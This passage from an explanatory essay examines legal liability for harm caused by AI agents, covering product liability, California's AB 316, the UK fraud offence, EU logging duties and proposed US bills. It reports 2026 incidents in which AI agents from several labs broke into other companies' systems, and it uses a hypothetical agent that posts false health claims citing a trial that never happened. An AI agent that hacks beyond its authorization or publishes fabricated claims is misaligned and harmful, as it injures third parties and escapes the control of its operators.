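Product liability goes further, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without having been careless. Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, would treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But strict product liability mainly covers injury and damage to property, so it would help a customer who stopped taking prescribed medicine and fell ill more than a customer who only wasted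 $40.

Courts have also been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide. The parties later agreed to settle. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* from Sen. Josh Hawley's office.

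### What California's AB 316 changes

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could fly to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. When he claimed it, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and awarded him about C$812. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) cites the case as an attempt to use the defence the bill was meant to block, and notes that no defendant is known to have succeeded with it.

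California's AB 316 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

The claimant still has to prove everything else. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) gives the example of a company that skips safety tests on navigation software, which then drives a car into a pedestrian. The pedestrian must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The company can reduce what it pays by showing that the car's maker was partly to blame for omitting a manual override. Similarly, the supplement firm could blame the model's provider, or argue that its own checks were as good as a reasonable firm's.

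Defendants may also still offer evidence about foreseeability, which is the least clear part of the law. A firm that cannot argue that the agent acted by itself can argue that nobody could have foreseen that the agent would cite a trial that never happened. According to the legislative analysis, the bill "seeks to foreclose" the claim that an AI acted unforeseeably, but the final text expressly preserves evidence about foreseeability. Courts will have to decide how much of the old defence firms can still raise as an argument about foreseeability.

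TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill would amount to strict liability and exclude evidence on foreseeability and user error. The September 2025 amendments largely address this objection by protecting that evidence. The law does not solve the defamed senator's main problem, because she must still prove actual malice.

### Crimes of failing to prevent something

EMM Legal's *Failure to prevent fraud* explains that, since 1 September 2025, a large organisation commits a crime in the UK if someone associated with it commits fraud to benefit it. Prosecutors do not have to show that any director knew about the fraud. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) says associated persons include employees, subsidiaries and anyone who performs services for the organisation. This would cover the supplement firm's reposting contractor. An organisation is large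 if it meets two of three tests: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees.

Under this offence, prosecutors do not have to prove the company's intent, but they must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a person committed the underlying fraud. A falsehood that only a software agent is responsible for therefore does not count. Someone commits fraud by false representation if they act dishonestly, intend a gain or a loss, and know that the statement is or might be untrue, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the person knew it was false.

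WilmerHale applies this to a finance director who approves an AI-written announcement that a contract has been signed, knowing it has not, and assumes any error will look like a system failure. In that case, the AI's role would be largely irrelevant. The firm also thinks an employee who understands AI's limits and approves text without checking it may be dishonest. Dishonesty is more doubtful if the approver clicked out of habit, as most of Anthropic's paid testers seem to have done.

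The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or if it was reasonable to have none. Browne Jacobson's *Navigating the new 'failure to prevent fraud' offence* (2024) explains that the organisation must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that its procedures were reasonable. WilmerHale recommends that reviewers check both the statement and its sources, and that organisations keep prompts, drafts and approval records. Those records are also the best evidence of any dishonesty by employees, which prosecutors must prove to convict the organisation.

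Companies may also settle without testing whether the fraud took place. In 2016 Sarclad, a British supplier to the steel industry, settled a case that included a charge of failing to prevent bribery. In 2019 the three individuals accused over the same dealings were acquitted.

American food and drug law already allows convictions without proof of intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over a rat-infested warehouse. Prosecutors had to show only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation, though proving that he was powerless to do so would have been a defence. The same statute makes it an offence to sell a dietary supplement with misleading labelling. In *Kordel v. United States* (1948), the Court counted pamphlets shipped separately from the goods as labelling. If a court treated the posts as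 labelling too, the supplement manager could be guilty of a misdemeanour without having heard of the trial. Intent to defraud would make the offence a felony.

### Duties to keep records

The detailed logging rules in the EU's AI Act apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations using the systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

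An ordinary content pipeline is not high-risk, because the listed uses include hiring, credit scoring and policing but not marketing. Systems intended to influence how people vote are listed, so an agent that writes messages to sway voters would need logs, while a tool that only organises a campaign's logistics would not. Even for high-risk systems, the rules expressly require a record of who approved an output only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must identify the people who verified a match.

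Article 50 covers more pipelines. It requires publishers to disclose that AI wrote a text informing the public on a matter of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The article sets no standard for how thorough the review must be, so a firm may be tempted to rely on batch approval.

American proposals are narrower. The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill, would make consumer-facing agents keep records of their actions, according to The Regulatory Review. It would probably not cover an agent that a firm uses for its own marketing. A House proposal would require companies to preserve forensic records of certain incidents, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

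### How a missing log can decide a case

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced or absent. The claimant normally bears it, so a missing log helps the operator unless a rule shifts the burden.

In *Public Health Trust v. Valcin* (1987), a woman sued over a sterilisation operation whose surgical report was missing. The Florida Supreme Court held that if a patient shows that missing records prevent her from proving negligence, the hospital must prove that it was careful. The court relied on the hospital's legal duty to make the record. A supplement firm generally has no such duty to record its agent's steps, so a court would have to create one before applying the same rule.

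The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not, the court must presume the product defective, though the defendant can rebut the presumption. The Directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not damage to reputation.

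Other rules have a similar effect without a presumption. A UK company that cannot document its checks will struggle to prove it had reasonable procedures, and an American advertiser with no evidence on file for its claims has already broken the law. Tamper-evident logs are therefore most useful to operators who expect to have to prove something themselves. In an American criminal trial, the Constitution prevents any of these rules from shifting the burden of disproving intent to the defendant.

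### A test of criminal law: the 2026 intrusions

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed intrusions by their own models. Nobody doubts that a person who did the same would face prosecution, whereas people can dispute whether a false post counts as a lie. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports would make them read like an indictment. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Ohm and several lawyers who disagree about the legal consequences.

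The main federal hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who once led the department's cybersecurity unit, would not consider a charge under the present Act. According to Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, an Associated Press report, the former Justice Department official Kiran Raj thinks it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies intended the intrusions, and doubts that anyone could attribute an agent's intention to them.

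Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told the AP that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. The hacking statute punishes reckless damage, but only by someone who intentionally accessed the computer without permission. Elimu Kajunju, an attorney quoted by Johnson, argues that only the first company can claim ignorance, because after several incidents they all know what their agents can do. But a company can know that agents sometimes break in without knowing that one is doing so now. Repeated incidents are therefore better evidence of recklessness than of intent, and the statute requires the intrusion itself to be intentional.

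Officials have shown little interest in testing these arguments. FBI director Kash Patel suggested focusing on people who create models to commit crimes. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that no prosecutor had filed charges by mid-October.

On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the hacking statute to agents' operators and developers. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report, adds that state attorneys general could also prosecute. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. This is close to a negligence standard and would remove most of the difficulty that Bailey and Raj describe.

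The test for operators is less clear. Mills describes it as "knowingly running an AI agent that recklessly causes computer hacking damage", which seems to mean that the agent must be reckless. A court would then have to decide what it means for a program to consciously disregard a risk. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes the test as reckless deployment by the user, which would again require evidence of what the user knew.

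Ohm suggested relying more on civil law. The FTC could treat intrusions as unfair or deceptive practices, victims could sue for damages, and Congress could impose strict liability. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm would apply strict liability to serious injuries and deaths. In the House, Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Several Republican senators at the hearing stressed competing with China instead. The Hawley–Murphy bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to the supplement posts.

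### The dispute over stricter liability

The main arguments for stricter rules are that they compensate victims and give operators a reason to supervise. Suppose the supplement firm's unchecked posts cost customers $50,000 a year. Paying someone to look up every citation would cost $10,000 and cut those losses to $5,000. The campaign earns $12,000 a year before checking or compensation. The table assumes that every customer with a valid claim sues.

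| Rule | What the firm does | Firm's annual profit | Losses left with customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only for proven intent | Publishes without checking | $12,000 | $50,000 |
| Negligence | Checks, and owes nothing more | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Strict liability | Stops, because checking and compensation would cost $15,000 | $0 | $0 |

Negligence law is enough to make the firm check. Strict liability also makes it consider whether the campaign is worth running. Few people sue over a $40 bottle, so in practice these incentives would be weaker unless customers could sue as a group or a regulator stepped in.

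The table leaves out the value of the accurate posts that strict liability also stops, and losing those posts is the core of the free-speech objection. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books they had not read, because booksellers would then sell only what they had inspected. A bot operator could make the same argument about reposts. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Court barred states from imposing liability without fault for defamation, a rule that still applies at least on subjects of public concern. Misleading advertisements receive no such protection. Intent-free rules are therefore constitutionally secure for the claim about the trial, but not for the accusation against the senator.

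Strict rules would be hardest on small operators. A large company can buy insurance and employ reviewers, while a hobbyist with one agent may be unable to do either. The UK offence exempts smaller organisations, but that exemption would also cover someone like MJ Rathbun's operator, whose agent did real harm. AB 316 has no size threshold, though it removes a defence without creating a new duty.

Strict liability can also punish people who did nothing blameworthy, an objection that applies even to defendants who can afford to pay. The *Model Penal Code* generally treats offences without a required mental state as violations, which carry no prison sentence. Ohm's strict liability proposal avoids the objection because it concerns compensation rather than punishment. The Hawley–Murphy bill requires fault, but under it a developer could be convicted of a crime for carelessness.
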